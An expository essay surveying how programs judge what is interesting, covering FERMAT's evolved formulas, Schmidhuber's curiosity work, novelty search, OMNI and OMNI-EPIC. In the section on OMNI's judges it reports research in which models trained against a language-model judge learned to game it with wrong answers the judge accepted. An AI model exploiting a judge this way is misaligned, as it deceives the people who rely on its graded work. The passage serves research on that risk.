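In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues returned to HR's approach with a new program, FERMAT. For comparison, they rewrote five of HR's measures as short formulas. An "item" here is any definition, conjecture or theorem the program has so far.

- applicability = examples ÷ (examples + non-examples)
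- parsimony = 1 ÷ (number of inputs + number of outputs)
- productivity = items that use the concept in their construction ÷ all items
- comprehensibility = 1 ÷ number of steps in the concept's construction
- novelty = items with the same examples and non-examples ÷ all items

Some of these differ from the originals. HR's parsimony depended on the size of the whole table. The novelty formula, as printed, gives a high score to a concept that shares its examples with many others, whereas HR scored such a concept low.

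Applicability seems a reasonable measure because a concept with no examples is rarely much use, but a program that scored concepts on applicability alone would rank highest a concept that does not distinguish any number from any other. Eight of the numbers from 1 to 20 are prime, so "prime" scores 8/20 = 0.4. "Even" scores 10/20 = 0.5, and "equal to itself", which is true of all 20 numbers, scores 1.0.

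Reversing the measure doesn't help, because "equal to 7", with an applicability of 0.05, would then rank above "prime", and "greater than itself", which has no examples, would rank above both. Favoring middling scores is no better, because "less than 9" scores 0.4, the same as "prime".

Adding more measures does not always solve the problem. Parsimony gives "prime", "even" and "equal to itself" the same score, because each takes a single number as its input. If the program starts with divisibility and equality, it can construct "even" and "equal to itself" in one step each, so both score 1 for comprehensibility, while "prime" takes two steps and scores 0.5. Adding applicability gives totals of 1.5 for "even", 2.0 for "equal to itself" and 0.9 for "prime". HR's version of novelty would count against "equal to itself", since "divisible by 1" and "no greater than itself" also cover all 20 numbers,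 but whether that would be enough depends on the weights.

### Theory building as a series of moves

FERMAT sets up theory building as a game for reinforcement learning. The position is a network of all the definitions, conjectures and theorems so far, with links that record how the program made each one. Nine kinds of move, which resemble HR's production rules, make definitions, and four make conjectures. Two more moves try to prove or disprove a conjecture, using an automatic prover called Z3.

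The smallest starting position for number theory contains zero, equality and the successor function, which adds 1 to a number. Repeating the successor function gives addition, and repeating addition gives multiplication. Using the same number for both inputs, which was also one of AM's heuristics, turns multiplication into squaring. Another move defines "x divides y" to mean that some number times x equals y.

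To choose a move, the program scores all its definitions and draws a few at random, with better odds for those that score higher. It lists moves that use these definitions, tries out a sample of them, and scores what each would produce. It then draws one of these moves at random, again with better odds for higher scores. The scoring formula therefore affects both which definitions the program works with and what it produces from them.

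Each episode lasted 60 seconds. Tsoukalas and colleagues counted how many items the program found from a fixed list. The list for number theory had 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures, mostly from an introductory textbook, plus a few famous conjectures such as Goldbach's. In reinforcement learning terms, finding an item on the list earned an extrinsic reward, and the scoring formula supplied the intrinsic reward that guided the program's moves.

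### Letting a language model write the formula

Tsoukalas and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and a process of selection to produce the formula. The model wrote short Python programs that scored a concept using facts such as how many examples it had, how many steps it took to construct and how many other items depended on it. In each of 64 rounds, the model received some of the more successful programs so far and wrote two new ones, each of which FERMAT tried in 16 episodes. Four populations developed separately to keep the programs varied.

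The procedure so far is a small-scale version of FunSearch, a method for evolving programs with a language model. In EvoAbstract, the researchers' own method, the model also searches the best programs every eight rounds for useful pieces of code and turns them into named functions that later programs can use. Lenat had done something similar by hand when he gave common pieces of EURISKO's heuristics their own slots.

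They tested the results from three starting points: the small one with zero, successor and equality; one with basic arithmetic, including addition, multiplication and divisibility; and a finite field, here a number system with 27 members. The finite field had its own list of 67 targets. The table shows the average number of targets found per episode, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Scoring method | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
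|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 4.7 (2.3) | 4.4 (2.2) | 2.3 (1.2) |
| Novelty | 4.5 (2.4) | 5.1 (2.8) | 2.3 (1.5) |
| Parsimony | 4.9 (2.9) | 4.9 (3.1) | 2.6 (1.3) |
| Applicability | 5.0 (2.3) | 5.7 (3.1) | 2.9 (1.7) |
| Comprehensibility | 8.2 (2.8) | 8.6 (3.2) | 5.4 (1.9) |
| HR measures with equal weights | 6.6 (2.5) | 5.9 (2.8) | 3.9 (2.8) |
| Best of 64 programs by GPT-4o | 8.2 (4.1) | 9.5 (3.4) | 3.5 (1.9) |
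| FunSearch | 10.2 (1.7) | 22.4 (2.7) | 11.3 (4.1) |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 (3.0) | 24.0 (10.5) | 9.8 (4.8) |

Comprehensibility was the best of HR's measures and did better alone than in an equal mixture with the others. Applicability was only slightly better than choosing moves at random. The evolved programs did much better when starting from basic arithmetic and in the finite field, but only slightly better from the simplest starting point.

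The figures for FunSearch and EvoAbstract are averages of the best programs from four runs. EvoAbstract's lead of 1.6 targets in basic arithmetic means little because its runs varied by 10.5, and FunSearch did better from the other two starting points. The experiment is good evidence for evolving the formula, but not for adding the library of named functions. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the library sped up the early rounds from those two starting points and then caused a "lock-in", in which the model kept producing similar programs.

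The comparison was also somewhat unfair to HR. Its users were supposed to choose weights that suited their purpose, but Tsoukalas and colleagues tested its measures only one at a time and with equal weights. Each evolutionary run, by contrast, could try 128 programs against the target list. If their code computed novelty as the paper prints it, the poor result for novelty is also weak evidence about HR's version. Still, picking the best of many attempts cannot fully explain the gain. GPT-4o, a larger model, wrote 64 programs without feedback, and the best found 9.5 targets from basic arithmetic, less than half as many as FunSearch's.

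Even 24 targets are only 13 percent of the list, and they may represent fewer than 24 ideas. The researchers deliberately included redundant versions of concepts so that a program would get credit for any route, such as defining "even" as "divisible by 2" or as "double some number". The score also ignored whatever else the program made, so finding 24 targets among 100 items counted the same as finding them among 10,000. The averages therefore don't show what fraction of a program's output was on the list.

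### What the evolved formulas rewarded

Because the formulas are short programs, a reader can check what they measure. EvoAbstract's best program for the simplest starting point adds up ten ingredients with different weights. One of them, "uniqueness", takes a concept's examples, removes any that are also non-examples, and divides the number left by the number of examples plus one. No example is also a non-example, so nothing is removed and the result depends only on the number of examples. For the numbers from 1 to 20, it is 8/9 for "prime", 10/11 for "even" and 20/21 for "equal to itself". Despite its name, this ingredient does not compare the concept with any other.

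"Example balance" is the number of examples divided by one more than the number of non-examples. It gives about 0.6 for "prime", 0.9 for "even" and 20 for "equal to itself". Its weight is only 0.05, but that still adds 1 to the score of "equal to itself", which could outweigh several other ingredients unless code omitted from the paper caps it. The language model had produced a more extreme version of applicability, and selection had not removed it.

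Tsoukalas and colleagues noticed a related failure, in which their best formulas scored "equals" too highly. The concept is important early on, when there is little else to build with, but the program kept returning to it and filled the theory with redundant or empty statements. They did not trace the cause, but part of it may be a component called "influence", which has the largest weight and counts the items a concept came from and the items that came from it. Each time the program builds on "equals", this score rises, which makes the program more likely to build on it again. AM's rules could create a similar loop, because by Colton and colleagues' count, 33 of its 43 rules for rating concepts based a concept's interest on that of something else.

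Many of the targets depend on primes, but by the time the program found primes, its theory had become so large that it rarely chose a useful move involving them. It also found few of the conjectures on the list, probably because there are fewer correct ways to state a conjecture than to define a concept. In the finite field, it defined the sum of three copies of a member but did not conjecture that this sum is always zero.

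### The textbook behind the formula

The weight of 0.2 for influence came from an evolutionary process that favoured formulas that found more of the 180 targets. People had chosen those targets, so the list reflected the judgement of Tsoukalas and colleagues and of the textbook's authors, much as Lenat's rules reflected his. The program works without a teacher during an episode, but the list served as a teacher throughout the formula's development.

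A list has advantages over rules. It is much easier to name 180 things that mathematicians care about than to explain how to recognize them, and anyone who disagrees with the list can change it and evolve a new formula. A better prover than Z3, with its limit of two seconds per conjecture, would settle more of FERMAT's conjectures, but the list would still determine which formulas survived. Far better provers already exist; Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, notes that an OpenAI model has disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

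A defender could reply that the list is only training material, and that mathematicians also learn their taste from textbooks and then apply it to new problems. The published scoring programs use general features, such as the number of construction steps, and do not check for particular concepts. If these features distinguish the valuable parts of known mathematics, they might also pick out valuable concepts that nobody has thought of.

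Researchers could begin to test this without new mathematics. They could leave the targets about primes off the list, evolve a formula on the rest, and see whether it found the omitted targets more often than a random search did. They could also try a formula from number theory in the finite field. Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved separate formulas for each starting point and did not report either test.

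Nobody appears to have published a test of these formulas on new mathematics in the year since. In November 2026, Gangloff wrote that no one had measured any such proxy for interestingness against what mathematicians single out. Gangloff's own formula, derived from mathematicians' choices of theorems, partly carried over to other collections of theorems. But it ranked a chosen definition above an unchosen one only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. This is discouraging for FERMAT, whose formulas have to rate definitions before every move, though it is not a direct test of them.

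## Curiosity and novelty search, where the learner rewards itself

HR's weights and FERMAT's target list both came from people's ideas about what is worth finding in mathematics. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, has argued since the early 1990s that a learner can manage without such guidance if it rewards itself for getting better at predicting or compressing what it observes. On this view, something is interesting only while it has regularities that the learner is able to learn but has not yet learned.

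In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) contrasted this approach with EURISKO. He wrote that Lenat had programmed EURISKO's measure of interest in advance, and that the measure became less and less suitable as EURISKO built new concepts "with the help of human intervention". A learner that seeks progress keeps changing what it finds interesting, because its progress depends on what it already knows and what it can easily learn next.

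The criticism fits AM better than EURISKO, which could at least revise its own rules, though in mathematics it never got far beyond Lenat's.

### Paying for saved bits

Prediction and compression are closely related, because a learner that predicts well can recover everything it has seen from its predictor and a list of the predictor's mistakes. Suppose it has seen 1,000 signals, each on or off, and its predictor gets 990 of them right. The position of each mistake takes about 10 bits to store, so the ten mistakes take about 100. If the predictor takes 200 bits, the total is about 300 bits instead of 1,000.

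In *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), the reward is the number of bits saved by the latest improvement:

r(t + 1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t + 1), h)

Here p(t) is the learner's model at time t, h is everything it has observed up to time t + 1, and C is the number of bits it needs to record h with a given model. C has to include the size of the model, because otherwise a model that stored the whole history would get a perfect score without having found any regularity.

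The formula compares the old and new models on the same history. Suppose the old model encodes the learner's record in 600 bits, and then more signals arrive. The old model would need 800 bits for the longer record and the new one needs 650, so the reward is 150. Comparing 650 with the original 600 would wrongly suggest that the learner had got worse.

Schmidhuber reserved the word "discovery" for an unusually large saving from compression. His example was Newton's law of gravity, which is short but greatly compresses the records of many falling objects. He applied the same idea to art, music and jokes. His evidence for this was anecdotal, so he proposed experiments on people.

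Compression can also measure the value of a new concept. Cao and Yang require a concept's definition to use fewer bits than the concept saves across a whole family of problems. For example, if "prime" takes 40 bits to define and shortens ten statements by 12 bits each, it saves 80 bits. "Equal to itself", which some of FERMAT's formulas wrongly scored as interesting, shortens nothing. The endless theorems about intersecting a set with itself would also add no value after the first, because a learner that knows A ∩ A = A can derive the rest.

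Cao and Yang add that a concept should make some problems solvable in the available time that previously were not. They credit DreamCoder, a program that solves programming tasks, with a limited version of this. It turns the pieces its solutions have in common into named functions that it uses on later tasks. People still supply the tasks and the test of success.

### A constant light, a coin and a pattern

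A learner that rewards itself for progress can make the opposite choice from one that rewards itself for error. Suppose a learner watches three lights and guesses whether each will be on or off. The first is always on, a coin toss controls the second, and the third follows a complicated repeating sequence that takes practice to learn. The table gives invented counts of wrong guesses out of 100 in each of three periods, with the coin's results set to the expected average.

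| Light | Errors in period 1 | Errors in period 2 | Errors in period 3 | Progress from 1 to 2 | Progress from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating pattern | 40 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 15 |

If the learner's reward is its number of errors, the coin gives the highest reward in every period. Practice never reduces the 50 errors, so the learner has no reason to switch to another light. If the reward is the fall in errors, the pattern gives 25 and then 15, while the other lights give nothing. After the third period the pattern gives nothing either, and the learner has to look for a fourth light.

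Schmidhuber made the same argument with a dark room and a screen of white noise. The room is completely predictable. The noise carries a lot of information by Claude Shannon's measure, but a learner can never compress it. Both are boring by Schmidhuber's definition. His first curious agents, in 1990, predated this view and received a reward for prediction errors. He later described that design as optimistic, because it assumed that the predictor would improve wherever it made mistakes. In 1991 he began rewarding improvement in prediction instead.

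Measuring improvement is harder than it looks in the table. Real coin flips might produce 47 errors, then 53, then 49. The drop from 53 to 49 looks like progress, so a learner that counted drops and ignored rises would go back to the coin. One of the 1991 systems dealt with this by training a second network to predict how the first would change as it learned. For a coin, the changes cancel out over time, so the second network learns to predict no change.

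The learner also has to estimate how much progress it would make on things it has not tried. Schmidhuber described a world of red and blue boxes, where each red box contains a new, easily learned pattern and each blue box contains noise. The learner can learn little more from a box it has already studied, so it has to learn that unopened red boxes are worth opening.

This example also exposes a weakness, because the learner could spend its whole life on easy patterns if the red boxes never run out. A good enough predictor would learn what the patterns have in common and make less progress with each new box, so the learner would eventually look elsewhere. A weaker predictor would learn each box from scratch, and the learner would keep earning rewards from them. In principle, the part of the learner that chooses actions should give up small rewards now for larger ones later, but Schmidhuber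 acknowledged that the best way to do this is not computable.

### The noisy TV

Researchers call the coin trap the noisy TV problem, after an agent that cannot stop watching static. Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and colleagues tested it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). Their agents explored a simulated 3D maze, earning a reward for reaching the exit and a curiosity reward for failing to predict what they would see next. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random.

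The television slowed learning drastically, but in longer runs some agents eventually learned to reach the exit consistently. The trap was therefore less complete than the example of the three lights suggests. However, these agents were also rewarded for reaching the exit, while the learner watching the lights had no such reward.

Rewarding prediction errors had worked surprisingly well in many video games, where similar agents made progress without ever seeing the score. In these games, a player who does badly usually returns to a familiar screen, while one who does well sees new ones, so prediction error is a fair guide to the unexplored parts. The television made it a poor guide by providing unlimited surprises in one place.

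*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to the 1991 remedy with modern networks. Its method rewards an agent when the agent's model predicts better than the previous version did, and uses a second network to estimate how large the previous version's error would have been. In a noisy maze, agents trained this way explored more places than agents trained with rival methods.

### Learners that invent their own problems

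A program that invents concepts has to decide what to try as well as what to watch. Schmidhuber's *What's Interesting?* (1997) describes a system he built from two competing modules. Each could propose an experiment, written as a small program, and bet on the result. The other could make a different prediction or refuse the bet. The computer then ran the experiment, and the loser paid the winner.

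The losing module learned from the result, so the same bet would not win again. Neither module had an expected gain from betting on a coin toss. An experiment was worth proposing only when the two modules strongly predicted different results. Experiments also took time to run, which favoured those the computer could settle quickly.

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, went further and made the choice of problem part of the search for a solution. PowerPlay starts with a solver, which is a program or neural network that can do some set of tasks. It then looks for a new task together with a change to the solver, and accepts the first pair it finds that meets three conditions:

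- The old solver cannot do the new task.
- The changed solver can.
- The changed solver can still do every earlier task.

The search favours pairs that have short descriptions and are quick to check, so PowerPlay tends to find the simplest task that its solver cannot yet do. It then repeats the process with the improved solver.

An early task might be to print 1 when shown 1, which is trivial but counts if the solver cannot yet do it. If the changed solver copies any symbol it sees, no other copying task qualifies, because the solver can already do them all. The next task might be to reverse two symbols, or to do an old task in half the time, since a task can include limits on running time and solver size.

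Schmidhuber pointed out that searching for a problem and its solution together can be much faster than searching for a solution alone, because the program is free to choose an easy problem. Much of PowerPlay's work is checking that the solver has not lost any old skills. If the solver consists of fairly separate parts, PowerPlay can skip the tests for skills that a change could not have affected.

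Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, tried the method on a recurrent neural network, one whose outputs feed back into it. The network learned a growing set of skills for problems it had invented, and often reused parts of old skills in new ones. It also divided into modules without being instructed to, because tasks that disturbed few earlier skills were quicker to check.

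PowerPlay cannot get stuck trying to predict coin flips, since no solver could show that it had succeeded. But it can still set itself the task of memorizing a list of flips. A task may require a particular output for a particular input, so "when shown a 7, print this list of twenty coin flips" meets all three conditions if the solver has room to memorize the list. The same task with an 8 and a different list meets them too. Each such task is new and learnable, but learning it does not help the solver do anything else.

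Letting the learner improve old solutions gives some protection, because at some point it may be quicker to shorten an existing skill than to memorize another list. How much this helps depends on the tasks and solvers that the user allows. Schmidhuber suggested a minimum size for efficiency improvements, to prevent an endless series of tiny ones.

### Searching for behaviour that is merely different

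Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, proposed an even simpler standard. Their method, novelty search, rewards a program for behaving differently from earlier programs, whether or not it has learned anything or come closer to a goal. They argued for it in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011).

Their best-known experiments used a simulated robot in a maze, controlled by a neural network. An evolutionary algorithm tried many controllers, kept the better ones and altered them to make the next generation. In the goal-directed version, a controller scored well if the robot finished close to the exit. The harder maze had dead ends near the exit, and the only route to the exit first led away from it. A robot stuck in one of those dead ends therefore scored better than one that had found the start of the correct route.

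Novelty search ignored the exit. It described each robot's behaviour by the place where the robot finished, and scored the behaviour by its average distance from the most similar ones found so far:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) ÷ k

The d's are the distances to the k nearest behaviours. If k is 3, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores 2. One that finishes 8, 10 and 12 units from its neighbours scores 10 and is more likely to have offspring, even if it is farther from the exit.

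The comparison includes the current population and an archive of behaviours that were new when they appeared. Without the archive, the population could move from the left of the maze to the right and then back, because the left would look new once no robots were there.

In 39 of 40 runs on the harder maze, novelty search found a controller that reached the exit, while goal-directed search did so in only 3. In an easier maze both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. These results are strong evidence against using distance from the exit as the score, but they do not show that goals are useless in general. A score based on the length of the correct route would not have led robots into the dead ends.

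One objection to novelty search is that there are far too many ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley tested this by opening the maze's outer wall, so that robots could wander into unlimited empty space. Novelty search and goal-directed search then both failed in nearly all their runs.

They replied that most problems are more constrained than this. Thousands of different controllers drive a robot into the same wall, so there are far fewer behaviours than controllers. Once the search has used up the simple behaviours, it can find new ones only by producing more complicated controllers. They also developed a version that discards any behaviour that fails a minimum requirement, such as staying inside the maze. This deals with the open wall, but someone has to choose the requirement.

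Novelty search also rewards noise if noise affects the description of behaviour. If the search described each program by the first hundred symbols it printed, a program that printed random symbols would look new every time, and the archive would never fill up. HR's novelty measure avoided this problem because it compared how concepts sorted a fixed set of examples.

### Estimating progress in advance

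A learner can measure its progress only after doing the work, which is a serious drawback for a program that has to choose among thousands of possible tasks. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) start from this problem in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. They define interestingness as the progress a learner can expect from further effort, and ask whether past progress helps predict it.

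They treat the learner's data as a string of symbols and track how its shortest known description shrinks as the learner considers more complex models. The description's length may stay the same for a while, then drop suddenly when the models become complex enough to capture a new regularity. They call the gap since the last drop the stagnation length.

Under two general assumptions about which strings are likely, they prove that the chance of another drop roughly halves with each extra unit of stagnation. Leaving aside a correction term, a task with a stagnation length of 3 is about 128 times as likely to yield another drop as one with a length of 10. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter, so a task that just gave a small insight is a better prospect than one that gave a large insight long ago.

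Herrmann and Schmidhuber measure stagnation in bits of model complexity and convert it to running time with the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given size can run before halting. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so the proof does not directly apply to practical running times. They also found the same trends in experiments on three very simple systems that can in principle perform any computation.

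Expected progress depends heavily on which strings are assumed to be likely. One assumption favours short strings, and another favours strings that a short program can produce. If the current description is 20 bits longer than the largest model considered so far, the second assumption predicts about 95 times as much further progress as the first. A third assumption, which favours strings that are quick to compute, predicts almost none.

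Researchers have begun to use estimates of progress to train language-model agents. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), Gaven and colleagues trained an agent in a text-based world with a large set of goals, some of them impossible. Measuring progress separately on every goal would have taken too many attempts, so the agent learned to predict its chance of success from the wording of a goal. This let it apply what it had learned about one goal to similar ones. It then practised the goals on which its predicted success was changing fastest. Impossible goals showed no change and received little practice.

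Methods like this one usually rely on how large recent progress was, while Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that their theory gives more weight to how recent it was. Both approaches may be reasonable. The theory covers every string a computer could produce, whereas the goals in a designed world have much in common, so a large gain on one may well mean that related gains are close.

*Position* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), by the same researchers, makes the case more broadly. It calls for language models that can tell whether more reasoning about a problem is likely to be worthwhile, and gives three reasons why this is hard to learn. The things a model finds interesting change as it learns. Measuring how much the model learns from a task may take a full round of training. And when a model trains on a large batch of examples, it is difficult to tell which ones helped. The paper also warns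 that model-generated data may be shallow, so that a model training on it makes some progress at first and then none, as with the red boxes.

### What the designer still chooses

None of these methods needs a list of interesting things, but each leaves important choices to its designer.

| Method | What earns a reward | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | A wrong prediction | The observations and the predictor |
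| Compression progress | A shorter description of past observations | The observations, the model and how it learns |
| PowerPlay | A newly solvable task | The permitted tasks and solvers |
| Novelty search | Distance from earlier behaviour | The description of behaviour and the measure of distance |

The same reward formula can give different results depending on how the learner makes predictions. The digits of π look random to a simple statistical predictor, so a learner that relied on one would move on. But a short program can compute all the digits, so a learner able to search for such programs could earn a very large reward from them.

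The choice of observations matters just as much. According to Schmidhuber, a learner that predicts its own movements as well as its surroundings might invent new dances. If it also predicts the results of its internal calculations, it might look for number sequences that follow unknown mathematical laws. A designer who wants a curious program to discover mathematics therefore has to include calculations among the things it predicts.

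Lehman and Stanley described a robot's behaviour in the maze by its final position, and the goal was also a position. If they had counted wheel turns instead, a robot could have kept scoring as novel by spinning on the spot for longer and longer. Their search didn't use the exit's location, but it rewarded differences in final position, which mattered for reaching the exit.

Some researchers have tried to leave less of this to the designer. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) describes a program that invents spaceship designs and learns its own measure of difference. It searches for designs that are far apart, retrains a neural network to compress them, and uses the network's new descriptions to measure difference in the next search. Designs that are far apart force the network to change more, which connects novelty with compression progress. In *Coherence Progress*,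 Schaul, Pape and colleagues propose a measure of interest that works with a fixed compressor, so it does not depend on how well a particular learner improves. A designer still has to choose the compressor, and in DeLeNoX a designer had to decide that the program would make spaceships.

These choices leave less room for human taste than Lenat's rules or FERMAT's list, which both favoured particular results. Someone who gives a curious learner a camera limits what it can discover but does not specify which regularities in the pictures are better than others. The learner could find one that the designer had never noticed and be rewarded for it without anyone's approval.

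That independence is a drawback if the aim is to find concepts that people value. A learner that studied a million shop receipts might save many bits by noticing how often prices end in 99. Under the formula, this would qualify as a discovery and rank above a deep theorem that saved fewer bits on the same data. Gangloff notes that the measures that systems learn from their own exploration, including Schmidhuber's, do not consider what people select.

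Schmidhuber argued for curiosity because he expected a learner with a better model of its world to reach whatever goals it was given later more quickly, and several of his experiments supported this. He also accepted that someone can always design a world in which looking for regularities makes a learner do worse.

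## OMNI, where a language model says what is interesting

A learner that rewards itself for learning progress ignores noise, but it can still spend its time on trivial tasks. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement takes a little practice and there is always another to learn, so the agent keeps making progress. The group included Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who had argued for novelty search in 2011. The paper proposes asking a language model which tasks people would find worth learning.

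### Learning progress with a filter

OMNI first estimates learning progress. It regularly tests the agent on each task and keeps two running averages of the success rate, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly. A gap between them means the agent is getting better or worse. OMNI counts both as progress, so the agent also goes back to skills it is forgetting.

The program then sends a language model a description of the simulated world, a list of tasks the agent already does well, and a list of tasks to assess. The prompt also includes some examples and the agent's goal, which is to learn "as many interestingly different skills as possible". If the model labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies that task's weight by 0.001. OMNI then picks tasks at random, with probability proportional to their weights.

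Suppose an agent's progress is 0.2 on making a stone pickaxe, 0.3 on collecting seven pieces of wood and 0.3 on collecting eight. If it chose tasks in proportion to progress alone, it would practise making the pickaxe 25 percent of the time. If the language model labels both wood tasks boring, their weights fall to 0.0003 each, and the agent practises making the pickaxe 99.7 percent of the time.

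Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft in which a player gathers materials and makes tools. They treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting, then added 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. A second test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, each made of up to five instructions in a row. A third used AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks.

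The table shows the median number of tasks the agent learned across ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent's success rate reached 20 percent, or 60 percent in the kitchen.

| Test | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agent learned more of the boring tasks too, probably because making tools requires collecting the same materials several times. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with their own labels for which tasks were interesting, the results barely changed, so the model had sorted the tasks about as well as they had.

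But the designers had made the boring tasks by repeating interesting ones with different numbers. In further tests they used combined tasks and reworded ones, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". Spotting these takes some understanding of language, which HR's formulas did not have, but little judgement about which of two really different tasks matters more.

In the kitchen, the language model GPT-4 proposed the tasks and wrote the code that checked for success. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not pick up the apple. GPT-4 proposed slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. The two rival methods used randomly generated tasks with up to ten steps, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing bread. Most of these were too hard for the agent. OMNI may therefore have done better in the kitchen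 because it proposed easier tasks, whether or not they were more interesting.

### OMNI-EPIC, which also writes the worlds

OMNI could only choose tasks within a world that someone had already built. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had a language model write the world as well. Their system starts with three task descriptions in an archive and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the most similar ones, including tasks the agent failed.
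2. A language model receives these tasks and proposes a new one in ordinary English.
3. A language model turns the proposal into code for a physics simulator. The code defines the objects, how they move, what earns a reward and when an attempt ends. If the code does not run, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to fix it.
4. A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive. If it labels the task uninteresting, the system discards it.
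5. A simulated robot practises the task, starting from what it learned on the most similar task it has mastered.
6. A separate piece of code checks whether the robot succeeded. Solved tasks go into the archive. The language model revises failed ones a limited number of times, and if the robot still fails, the system stores them as failures.

For example, the robot learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too. When the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the system left the pushing out of later tasks with platforms.

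Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one that had no archive and one that never asked for interesting tasks. To measure variety, they placed each task on a map according to its description and code, then counted how many squares each system filled. The full system filled the most, though they ran each version only three times. This is reasonable evidence that asking for interesting tasks produces more varied ones.

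The full system also did best on a measure of progress that counted the interesting, suitably difficult tasks the robot solved. However, a language model decided which tasks were interesting, so this measure used much the same standard that had guided the full system.

In a separate study, fifty people judged whether the robot had completed its task, and their ratings agreed with the system's 72.7 percent of the time. They did not rate whether the task was worth doing, so the study supports the success check in step 6 but does not test the language model's choice of interesting tasks.

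### Why use a language model at all?

Zhang and colleagues do not define interest, because they think any fixed definition would fail. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For instance, a program rewarded for novelty can produce endless solutions that differ only superficially. But people often recognize an interesting idea without being able to define what makes it interesting, and they write about what interests or bores them. Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model trained on this writing has learned human standards that nobody has put into a formula.

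The OMNI paper acknowledges that the language model's verdict is also a measure, and expects that a task generator trained to score well with the model would eventually produce tasks that the model rated highly for bad reasons. It suggests having people keep rating the model's choices and retraining the model on those ratings.

Experiments in which language models mark answers show that this worry is realistic. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes training models on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. In a dozen runs, the model learned to give a kind of wrong answer that the judge accepted. One judge had a deliberate flaw, and a model began to exploit it after about 300 accepted examples. In another run, the model produced answers of the suspect kinds only 5 times in 76,800 and never learned to exploit them. A flaw in the judge therefore does harm only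 if the generator comes across it often enough.

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC put little pressure of this sort on their judges, because neither trains its task generator on the judges' verdicts. Doing so would increase the danger, and the problem would be harder to detect than in mathematics, where answers can be checked against an answer key.

Retraining on human ratings may help less than Zhang and colleagues hope. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a language model used to judge software. Its designers adjusted it until it agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on a small sample, but it agreed only 51.9 percent of the time on the full set of cases.

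### Old taste and impressive prose

A judge that learned from existing writing may undervalue ideas that nobody has written about favourably yet. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, point out that AI researchers were unsure for many years about the potential of deep neural networks. A model trained on the papers of that time would probably have reproduced that uncertainty. In mathematics, Gangloff found that a language-model judge's advantage over simple measurements came from information about which results people already teach and list.

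Faldor and colleagues suggest that a language model might judge well beyond its training data if it could see a growing archive of discoveries, but they did not test this. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) offers some evidence that learned taste can carry over to new work. It describes a judge trained on citations that also worked on papers from later years and from fields it had not seen. This evidence is limited because citations reflect the work a community takes up and provide little information about ideas it neglects.

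Another reply is that the unusual ideas current models produce are mostly not good ideas that people have overlooked. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six language models with the work that researchers went on to publish. Experts then rated some of the proposals without knowing which were by AI, and gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper. The experts may have shared their fields' blind spots, but their ratings are still a reason not to reward a program simply for departing from human taste.

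The same study suggests that models may be better at sounding promising than at having promising ideas. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) mentions a similar finding from earlier work. People rated language models' ideas as more novel than experts' ideas, but the advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. People can evidently overrate an idea based on its description, and a language model that sees only a description of a task has no obvious way to avoid the same mistake.

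### Do models choose as people do?

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption behind OMNI more directly in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They gave five language models a game that 175 people had already played. In each round, a player chose one of six potions to make, then guessed the order of its ingredients. Four-ingredient potions were harder than two-ingredient ones, and knowing the recipe for one potion could help with another. Players had 144 free rounds and earned nothing extra for learning any particular recipe.

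A player could succeed in almost every round by finding one recipe and repeating it. Most people instead gradually tried different potions, and their choices varied from person to person. Most of the models either kept making a potion they had already solved or did surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model resembled one another. Prompting the models to reason first, or to act as a student in the experiment, helped only a little.

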